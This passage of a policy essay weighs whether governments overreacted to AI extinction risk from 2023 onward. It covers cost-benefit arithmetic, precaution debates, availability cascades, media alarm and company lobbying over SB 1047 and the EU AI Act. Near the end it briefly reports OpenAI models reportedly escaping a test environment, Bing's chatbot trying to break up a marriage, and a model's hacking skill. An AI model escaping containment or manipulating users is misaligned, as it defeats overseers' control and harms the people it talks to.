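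The least certain figure is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and their own best guess is five times higher. But on their cautious assumptions, the programme would no longer be worth its cost if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points, and nobody can measure such a reduction to within a factor of two. AI also accounts for only about $10 billion of the cost, so the programme could be worth funding for its pandemic measures even if the AI part did nothing.

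### Where the arithmetic misleads

If the possible loss is large enough, the rule can justify almost anything. At a 1% chance of extinction, it would support spending up to £1.36 trillion, about half of Britain's annual output, on a measure that removed the whole risk. Counting all eight billion people alive would raise that limit more than a hundredfold, and counting everyone who might ever live would in practice remove it. Shulman and Thornley reject counting everyone who might ever live as a basis for government policy, because it would commit the living to enormous sacrifices, such as cutting medical care to pay for underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They argue that the deaths of people now alive are reason enough for governments to do much more than they do.

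A second weakness is that the measure may not reduce the risk at all, or may increase it. Meyer counts counterproductive measures as a form of overreaction, and mentions the argument that drone strikes and torture helped jihadist groups to recruit. AI rules could backfire if they pushed development towards less careful companies or countries. Anyone who uses the size of the loss to justify a measure also has to multiply that loss by the chance that the measure causes it. If the £100 million programme had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, the expected harm would be £136 million, more than the programme costs.

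The money also has other uses. At £2 million a life, £100 million spent on road safety should save 50 people, and £10 billion should save 5,000. It is far easier to verify that road safety spending saved lives than that a precaution changed the chance of extinction. A government that faces several possible catastrophes may also be unable to afford every precaution that passes the test on its own, because each one leaves less money for the others.

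So a measure can easily pass the break-even test, and passing shouldn't count for much without some account of how the measure would reduce the danger. Failing is more informative, because a measure that can't pay for itself even when the loss is £136 trillion probably removes almost none of the risk.

### Precaution and Sunstein's criticism

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, the philosopher Huw Price argued for precaution in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) on the grounds that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is the break-even rule in words. Under this rule, the common complaint that year that extinction was too unlikely to discuss holds only if the probability is small compared with the stakes. Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, adds a reason for governments to step in: AI companies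 have limited incentive to prevent harms that fall on society as a whole because they do not bear the cost.

Some defenders of precaution argue that governments should act even when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. Economists call that situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes AI as a prime example of a technology that warrants this strategy.

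The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, set out when it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recounts Gardiner's example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Most people would take B. Gardiner's conditions are that there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the extra gain from taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be credible, which stops people from demanding action against anything they can imagine.

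Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who has written about precaution for decades, thinks the conditions are rarely all met at once. In his view, AI fails the condition that the gains given up be small, because eliminating its worst cases entirely would also mean giving up "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", which people care about a great deal. When a precaution requires giving up almost nothing, he finds the argument for it sound but trivial.

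In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) is harsher on the strong precautionary principle, which requires anyone whose activity might create a risk to prove that the activity is safe. He objects that the principle "leads in no directions at all", because regulation creates risks too. A rule that delays an AI system may also delay a medicine the system would have helped discover, so anyone who followed the principle consistently would have to forbid both the system and the rule.

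But in a shorter essay, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, and compares this to insurance. He later advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by guarding against it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

For AI in 2023, those questions have different answers for different measures. Extinction is far worse than any other outcome on the list. A duty to report test results gives up almost none of AI's benefits, so the case for it holds even with considerable doubt about the probability of extinction. A long moratorium gives up many of those benefits, so justifying it requires much stronger evidence that the danger is real and that a pause would reduce it.

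### Buying information first

Governments can also pay to find out more before they decide. The US federal guidance on regulation that applied until 2023 told agencies to consider putting off a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein notes that the ignorance that makes waiting attractive also makes it hard to estimate those costs.

An invented example shows why information about a danger can be worth paying for even when immediate action isn't. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, and that a £10 billion measure would prevent £500 billion of losses if it is and nothing if it isn't. Acting at once has an expected benefit of £5 billion, half of what it costs. Now suppose that £100 million of testing would reveal whether the danger is real. The government would then buy the measure only if it was, for a net gain of £490 billion. A 1% chance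 of that gain is worth £4.9 billion, almost fifty times the cost of the tests.

Real tests are less reliable. If the tests missed the danger half the time and raised a false alarm in a tenth of the harmless cases, the gain would fall to about £1.5 billion, which is still a good return on £100 million. There would be no gain if ministers ignored the results or received them too late. Timing is difficult because, as Meyer points out about military attacks, warnings are most reliable when few options remain, and by then they are less useful than they would have been earlier.

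Much of what governments did in 2023 was gather information. Britain set up an institute to test models, and Biden required companies to report on theirs. Such measures should be judged by the decisions they could improve, not dismissed because they did not themselves make any model safer. It is fair to ask what a government would have done with an alarming result.

### Concern, motives and measures

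Arguments about the 2023 turn often conflate three questions: whether the concern was warranted, whether the motives behind the response were sound, and whether the measures fitted the danger. The answers can differ. For example, a prime minister might host a summit about a real danger mainly to look like a world leader, and the resulting agreement might do nothing to reduce that danger.

Whether a policy is an overreaction depends on the concern it addresses and the measures it takes. Motives matter for judging politicians and help explain a policy's design, but they don't belong in the comparison of its costs and benefits. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that leaders who feel vulnerable to voters sometimes overreact on purpose, to claim credit or look tough, and that such policies can occasionally be effective.

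A concern can be true even if the people raising it have bad motives. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its source the genetic fallacy. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Critics point out that extinction warnings can make AI companies look both powerful and responsible. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply that many who signed the 2023 extinction statement, including academics and people from civil society, did not share the executives' possible interests. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument carefully, and readers can see who signed the statement because the list is public.

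A speaker's motives affect how much weight a warning deserves when listeners have little else to go on. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a danger is real, then hears a warning from an expert who would be five times likelier to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. The odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of just under 5%. If the expert would have given the warning either way, because it helps to sell a product, the probability stays at 1%. The critic is right to discount the warning, but wrong to treat it as evidence that the probability is below 1%.

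A company's interests are more useful for judging the measures it supports than for judging the danger. A firm that lobbies for a licensing system may want one that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Readers can check this by looking at who would have to comply and how much it would cost them. The rule could be bad even if everything the firm said about the danger was true.

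## Whether vivid events and media attention drove the turn

Media attention helps explain why governments took up extinction risk in 2023 rather than several years earlier or later, but it explains much less about what they then did. Critics who blame vivid fears often draw on a 1999 theory by Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran about how public alarm grows. The theory covers true warnings as well as false ones, so showing that fear of AI spread this way does not show that the fear was mistaken.

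### How alarm spreads

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In one of their experiments, most participants thought that letters such as K come first in English words more often than third. The opposite is true, but words that start with K are easier to think of. The shortcut works well when memorable events are also common, but it misleads people when newspapers report every plane crash and few heart attacks.

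Kuran and Sunstein (1999) added a social explanation in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. A striking event gets people talking about a danger. In an informational cascade, others who have no good information of their own take the talk as a sign that the danger is real and start talking about it too, which makes it even easier to call to mind. Meanwhile, in a reputational cascade, doubters notice that doubt makes them look stupid or callous, so some keep quiet or pretend to agree. The two cascades reinforce each other until politicians face what looks like a unanimous demand for action. Kuran and Sunstein call the whole process an availability cascade.

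An invented example shows why a crowd's agreement can be weak evidence. Suppose people say in turn whether a chemical is dangerous. The odds start even, and each person has one private clue that is right two times in three. The first two people follow their own clues and both say it is dangerous. Each clue doubles the odds of danger, so they are now 4:1. A third person whose clue points to safety still gets odds of 2:1 in favour of danger, so she sensibly agrees with the others, and so does everyone after her. From then on, nobody's answer depends on their own clue, so the odds stay at 4:1 however many people speak, and there is still a one in five chance that the whole crowd is wrong.

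Some people, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein don't assume that these people are dishonest or harmful, and think their campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy about neglected problems.

Their main example of a harmful cascade is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there. A school and a neighbourhood later went up around the site. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers ran stories of burnt children and black sludge. The Environmental Protection Agency found some contamination in 1978 but judged it not threatening.

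Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door organising protests and told her neighbours to report every symptom to officials. She once took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Residents shouted at the governor, Hugh Carey, that he was a murderer. Carey, who was in a close contest for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. Anyone who questioned the evidence risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 the press reported a study, which scientists later discredited, that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. That same year Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. By 1994 the total had reached $13.6 billion. The agency had meanwhile taken 6,000 samples and found "no evidence of environmental contamination".

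### The technopanic argument

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, was criticising the alarm about AI by June 2023. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) warned of "threat inflation", meaning stirring up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. He wanted the word "existential" kept for threats to humanity's continued existence, because loose use trivialises it. He was criticising how critics of social media used the word, but his complaint fits Kamala Harris's London speech much better than Sunak's. Like Sunstein, he argued that precaution carries its own risks, and he thought bans or a world regulator could create bigger dangers than they removed.

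A year later Thierer joined the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute in calling the reaction a technopanic. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley 2024) starts the story in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The first articles about generative AI dealt with copyright and cheating at school. In their account, the tone changed in February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up his marriage. The pause letter and the extinction statement followed, and news outlets competed for the most alarming headline until *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June.

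Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list some signs of panic: religious language about end times, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and silence about what those controls would cost. They accept that AI poses real threats and that many critics discuss them calmly. But they object to scare tactics, which they think push lawmakers towards rules that could stop useful inventions.

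Weiss-Blatt is blunter when she writes alone. Her review of the following year, Techdirt's *2024*, describes a pattern in which "doomers" frighten people, the fear wins support for strict rules, and those who listened come to regret it. Her two examples are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047. She makes a good point about thresholds when she notes that the Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which would have outlawed Meta's Llama 2, a model that soon looked unremarkable.

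Her pattern fits the advocates better than the governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Governments signed a declaration and asked companies for test results. As for regret, the AI Act's lead author conceded that it may have set the bar too high, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while insisting that California could not wait for a catastrophe. The Bletchley summit came close to following Thierer's own advice from June 2023, which was for governments to keep talking to one another, develop informal norms and avoid a global regulator.

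### The steps in 2023

The striking events and the repetition are easy to document, but it is harder to say how much of the coverage was about extinction. This is because Weiss-Blatt and colleagues chose headlines for being extreme and did not count the rest.

Opinion polls suggest that the two open letters did not create the public's worry. In a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, two months before the pause letter, 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. General unease did grow quickly that year. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following August. But that question covers jobs and privacy as much as extinction, and ChatGPT was also spreading fast between the two surveys, so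 the rise cannot be credited to the letters alone.

People took cues from one another. The organisers of the extinction statement said they wanted to make concern easier to voice and to show experts how many colleagues shared it, which came close to describing the mechanism. Kuran and Sunstein would not necessarily disapprove. They imagine a case in which global warming is serious but anyone who says so is treated as a fanatic. Those who agree stay silent, and a campaign can free them to say what they already believed. Hinton and Bengio knew far more about neural networks than almost anyone else who signed. In terms of the chemical example, they were reporting clues of their own, while some of the later signatories from other fields may have been copying.

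Politicians also consulted each other. Good Morning America reported that Biden discussed AI with Barack Obama over lunch in June 2023, and that Obama sought out company leaders, campaigners and academics to inform the administration's approach. Whether this was a cascade depends on whether politicians gathered clues from several researchers or talked only to other politicians, who would mostly have offered opinions.

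The 2023 turn seems to differ most from Love Canal in its reputational pressure. Kuran and Sunstein expect doubters to fall silent as a cascade grows. But in 2023 Yann LeCun and others kept disagreeing in public, and Sunak's warnings drew mockery as well as praise. In Washington, labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to focus on harms that were already happening.

There is also little sign that voters demanded protection from extinction the way Love Canal residents demanded that Carey move them. If a cascade took place, it was probably what Kuran and Sunstein call a local one, which stays within a particular group, in this case officials, executives and researchers.

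### Biden and the *Mission: Impossible* film

The best-known evidence that vivid fears drove policy is a film. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*). The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with Biden, said that if the president hadn't been concerned already, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later Fortune (2023) went further than Reed, writing that the villain had "helped inspire" the order.

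The dates make the stronger version unlikely. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. By 5 April, the Associated Press had already reported that Biden was telling technology companies they must address AI's risks to society, the economy and national security (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*). Biden's council of science advisers also met him privately that spring to discuss the opportunities and risks, according to the American Institute of Physics. In a report carried by the Oregon television station KTVZ, officials declined to describe forthcoming executive orders but promised more action over the summer. People familiar with the work gave part of the credit to Jeff Zients, whose arrival as chief of staff in February coincided with ChatGPT's sudden success.

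The order's content is further evidence against the film's influence. It barely mentions loss of control, which would be strange in a policy inspired by a rogue AI. It gives more space to things Biden saw demonstrated. Quartz describes a session in which he and his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, had ChatGPT explain a lawsuit as if to a six-year-old and write a Supreme Court brief. He also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog in the Oval Office. Varanasi (2024) reports that he was apparently impressed. At other times he saw fake images of himself and heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. According to Boak and O'Brien, he prioritised labelling AI content because of the potential for fake images and sounds, and he worried about older people falling for scam calls in a relative's voice. So vivid experience probably did shape the order, but it pushed Biden towards watermarking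 and fraud prevention.

Officials can also repeat a fear they don't share. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, Kuran and Sunstein saw signs that officials did not believe terrorists were responsible but pretended to take the idea seriously, because denying it would have seemed reckless. The security measures that followed cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Biden's concern looks more sincere. Zients recalled him saying in private that the government could not move at its normal pace, and a meeting to review the order, scheduled for 30 minutes, lasted 70. These stories come from aides with an interest in making the president look engaged, and they are about AI in general, so they are weak evidence that he feared extinction. Less is known about Sunak's private views, but he told voters not to lose sleep, which a prime minister trying to gain politically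 from public fear would be unlikely to do.

### A danger with no past cases

The availability heuristic depends on examples people can recall, and nobody can remember AI causing human extinction, so the heuristic could also make people ignore the danger. Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade can dampen concern about a serious danger as well, and that such errors can lead to many deaths. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) adds that people sometimes treat a risk as nonexistent when the chance of harm over a lifetime is "far from trivial".

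Imaginary examples from films can't explain why governments changed in 2023, because *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and killer robots were just as easy to picture in 2013. Officials did have one real case to recall, which was social media. Biden thought the government had been late to deal with its risks and that young people's mental health had suffered as a result. Reed, who led the drafting of the order, had similarly lost faith in technology companies, according to Politico's profile of him, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. The memory of regulating too late would have made both men act quickly on AI, whichever danger they had in mind.

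ChatGPT was new, and it mostly made AI's abilities vivid. A president who watched it draft a legal brief learned something true about how far the technology had come. Hinton also had good reason to reconsider his old forecasts after seeing GPT-4. The Bing conversation was just as memorable but less informative. It showed that Microsoft could not fully control what its chatbot wrote, but not that AI might cause extinction. Microsoft's chief technology officer compared it to an ordinary software bug that happened to produce one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history.

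People who picture something frightening often stop paying attention to its probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report two experiments. In one, people who read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water would pay about the same to eliminate the risk even when it was ten times larger. In the other, people asked for about the same payment to face a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to face a certain shock. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think governments make the same mistake.

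The 2023 warnings made it easy to ignore the probability of extinction, since neither the extinction statement nor Sunak put a number on it. Ignoring the exact figure is sometimes reasonable, because a measure that imposes little burden can pass the break-even test across a wide range of probabilities. But the figure would have mattered a great deal for a long moratorium.

### Warnings from the companies themselves

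Sociologists have long called excessive public alarm a moral panic. In Stanley Cohen's classic account, journalists exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn the people involved as a threat to society, and the authorities bring in controls that outlast the panic. The targets usually have little power.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that fear of AI reverses this pattern, because the main people spreading it are the chief executives, chief scientists and big investors of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who direct it at an imagined version of their own products. In their view, the warnings work as marketing, since a technology that could destroy civilisation must be powerful, and distract from problems such as pollution and the exploitation of workers.

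They are partly right that AI developers were raising the alarm in 2023, and Sunak cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act. But many of those who signed the extinction statement had no company to promote. Warnings from insiders also weaken the comparison with moral panic, because the accusers Cohen described typically knew little about the people they condemned, whereas AI executives know their products very well. The executives also profit from those products, which is a separate reason to doubt them. A larger problem with the comparison is that a fear counts as a moral panic only if it far exceeds the real harm, and people disagree about whether the fear of AI does.

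### Telling a cascade from late recognition

The persistence of a fear proves little about whether the danger is real, because a fear based on repetition may not fade when journalists lose interest. Kuran and Sunstein say that mistaken beliefs can survive indefinitely, and Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems almost a decade after Love Canal. A quick collapse in concern about AI, however, would have counted against the view that governments had belatedly recognized a real danger, since we might expect such recognition to last.

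Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI barely changed after 2023, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, although Weiss-Blatt dates the peak of the AI panic to 2023 or early 2024. Government interest, however, fell in 2025 while models were improving quickly. Neither explanation predicts that decline, and a change of president accounts for it more simply.

A better test is whether officials respond to new evidence. In 2026 the Trump White House, which had scrapped Biden's order, began considering a formal government review of new models before release. The Week's *AI* gives three reasons. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking that it alarmed national security officials, other countries had begun writing their own rules, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had lost his post in March. The first reason fits late recognition, because officials who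 had shown little interest in AI safety changed course after seeing what a model could do. But the danger they saw was hacking rather than extinction, and the other two reasons are political.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A second burst of attention came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. His post had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By comparison, Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, about a million people saw his warning that "the world is in peril" in the first two days. After Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and a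 former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September two polls had found at least 71% opposed to a local one. People already angry about electricity bills may have been more ready to believe the worst of AI companies. He also suggests a cascade, in which a post gets noticed partly by luck and sets off a shift that an almost identical earlier post did not.

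He adds that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience does not make him more credible than Sharma. In *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agrees that "you cannot judge the importance of a topic" by the size of its cascade. He sees cascades in journalism, politics, start-ups and his own blog post. If he is right, enthusiasm for AI spreads the same way fear of it does, and no one can use the theory to dismiss only one of them.

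New evidence had also appeared by September. In July two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, and afterward more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Some of the people who backed Coxon were also well placed to judge. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Because they had evidence of their own, their agreement should count for more than another million views. But it should count for less than agreement from two independent observers, because colleagues at one company see much of the same evidence.

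## Whether AI companies and funded advocates steered it

AI companies and philanthropic donors both influenced what governments did in 2023 and 2024, but often in opposite directions. The companies mostly tried to weaken binding rules, while donor-funded advocates mostly wanted stronger ones. Critics tend to treat three separate claims as one: that leading firms wanted rules their rivals couldn't afford, that talk of extinction advertised their products, and that donors planted the worry inside government. The evidence is fairly good for a modest version of the donor claim, mixed for the advertising claim, and weak for the claim about rivals.

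### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Regulatory capture means steering regulation toward the interests of the firms it is meant to govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses a very broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers every way special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". On that definition, getting a rule weakened counts as capture just as much as getting one written. Critics of OpenAI and its peers in 2023 had a narrower complaint, that the companies wanted heavy regulation because it would keep competitors out.

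*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Officials who know little about a technology ask people who know more, and many of those people work for the companies. Other groups can also capture a regulator, including professions whose income AI may threaten, such as law and medicine.

The mechanism depends on fixed costs. Suppose a licence costs every developer $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $5 billion and 50% for one with sales of $10 million. The larger company might well welcome the licence because it burdens smaller competitors far more.

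The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in June 2023 with a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol on Sundays. Andreessen cast worried researchers as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. He also invests in AI start-ups, so he had money at stake. That October, Schneier and Sanders (2023) made a similar argument from the left in *AI Risks*. They thought the rules Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were asking for would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups.

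Compute thresholds are the main problem for this argument. Biden's reporting duty and California's SB 1047 both applied only above a very high compute threshold, and SB 1047 covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. In the example above, the company with $10 million in sales would pay nothing, while a company that had just spent $100 million on training would pay another 5%. Such a rule affects the leading companies and a few close challengers, so it is poorly suited to keeping start-ups out.

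Start-ups could still suffer indirectly, because many build on models that Meta and others release for anyone to download, and a developer afraid of liability might stop releasing its models. The Senate licensing framework of September 2023 is easier to suspect of industry influence than the other measures, because it set no compute threshold.

### Altman in Washington and Brussels

Altman gave the critics their best evidence on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Chief executives rarely ask for their own products to be licensed. The agency would be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to a caption in Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Altman also proposed independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication.

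But Altman told the senators that the rules shouldn't slow down small companies or open-source projects, and that the pressure should be on firms like his. IBM, a much older incumbent, sent a witness to the same hearing who opposed a new agency and wanted regulation of particular uses instead. Extinction hardly came up. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

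In Brussels, however, OpenAI had asked for lighter regulation. Perrigo obtained European Commission documents showing that three OpenAI employees met officials in June 2022 and were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency and human oversight. That September, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. The company asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have put many text and image generators in that category, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

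OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put lighter duties on a separate category, "foundation models". OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported creating that category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Altman had told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, then took it back.

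OpenAI did get what it wanted here, which is capture in Dal Bó's broad sense. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, and all three wanted less regulation of the models they sold. The papers date from before ChatGPT, so Altman could have changed his mind by the time he went to the Senate. If he did, he had changed it back by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. By then OpenAI had far more competitors than in 2023, so a company that saw licences as a barrier against rivals would have had more reason to want them.

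### Company positions on SB 1047

SB 1047 is the best test of the claim that leading AI companies wanted costly rules to hold back smaller rivals, because companies had to take a position on a specific bill that was close to becoming law. If that claim were true, the richest companies should have supported the bill. The table lists the main positions in 2024.

| Company or group | Position | Main stated reason |
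|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Frontier AI is a federal matter, and the bill could drive talent out of California |
| Google and Meta | Opposed | Burdens on developers; Meta also stressed the risk to open models |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | After amendment, the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Supported | Governments should regulate AI as they do other products that could endanger the public |
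| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups | Opposed | Harm to start-ups and open models |
| More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies | Supported | The most powerful models may soon pose severe risks |

OpenAI, Google and Meta fought the bill even though they could have afforded an auditor and a safety protocol. Investors in small companies also fought it, as the capture theory would predict, though the bill exempted nearly every company they had invested in. The only big developers that favored it were Anthropic, though hesitantly, and xAI, a newcomer trying to catch up. Musk might have hoped to slow his rivals down, but xAI was already building a very large computing cluster, and the bill would soon have covered it too.

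Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to move toward supporting the bill, and it did so after getting it weakened. In July 2024 it asked lawmakers to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. Lawmakers made most of the changes it wanted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom in favor of the bill, adding that he was not certain about his conclusion.

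Defenders of the capture theory can reasonably answer that OpenAI disliked a state law because it wanted a federal licence. If so, it should have pushed for one. The three Senate bills it endorsed in July 2024 would have put the American safety institute into law, opened public computing resources to researchers and paid for AI education, but none would have created a licence.

A simpler explanation, which fits the evidence better, is that companies like to be seen to favour regulation in general but resist particular rules that bind them. In September 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked a closed meeting that included Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg whether government needed a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Eleven months later, Altman's OpenAI and Zuckerberg's Meta opposed SB 1047.

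### Access and lobbying money

Companies had very good access in 2023, whatever they used it for. About 40 businesses and trade bodies sent people to Bletchley Park, and on the second day a few of their leaders joined a much smaller group of governments. Sunak interviewed Musk on stage in London afterwards. Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and academics complained in an open letter that it shut out the workers and communities AI affected most. This uneven attendance probably influenced the agenda, because companies that build frontier models know most about testing them and little about how a faulty benefits algorithm affects claimants.

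Lobbying grew quickly, but most of the growth came after the turn had begun. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying Washington on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, whose leaders didn't sign the extinction statement, spent about $19 million on lobbying across all subjects in 2023, more than 35 times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. These figures don't include Altman's meetings with heads of government, which cost little and may have mattered more.

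Researchers who study capture in AI policy mostly worry about too little regulation. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts, who most feared no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The last of these fits the complaint that attention to extinction risk crowded out bias and fraud. Excessive rules that protect incumbents, which Altman was accused of seeking, were not among the experts' main concerns. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, making it the most cited channel.

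One way to capture an agency is to bury it in technical material that only the industry can produce. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for capture in 2,664 substantial comments to federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, while governments, universities and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little sign that comments alone give companies control over what officials know.

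But outsiders can compete most easily in public comments, and a company with something delicate to ask for would use a private meeting. Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule that suits a company isn't proof of capture, because officials may have chosen it for other reasons.

### Extinction as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He was thinking of academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts that its technology will transform society, but say the change will be for the worse. A critic who says social media companies can control minds, for example, is repeating their sales pitch to advertisers. People now often use the word for executives who warn about their own products, which accuses them of cynicism rather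 than the gullibility Vinsel described.

Some evidence supports the cynical version. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. The decision brought enormous publicity, and the company released the whole model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Investors who hear that a technology might overpower humanity may also conclude that it will be capable enough to do office work well.

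OpenAI's founders warned about AI before they had anything to sell, and they were no calmer in private, which suggests the warnings weren't just advertising. Altman published his line about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded the company. That May, according to emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should get there first. In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that they feared one person could gain absolute control over such an AI. The founders also wanted money and power, and their fear gave them a reason to build what they were afraid of, but they seem to have believed their own warnings.

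The idea is also much older than the industry, and two people who raised it early had no AI products to sell. In 1951, Alan Turing said he expected machines to take control. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

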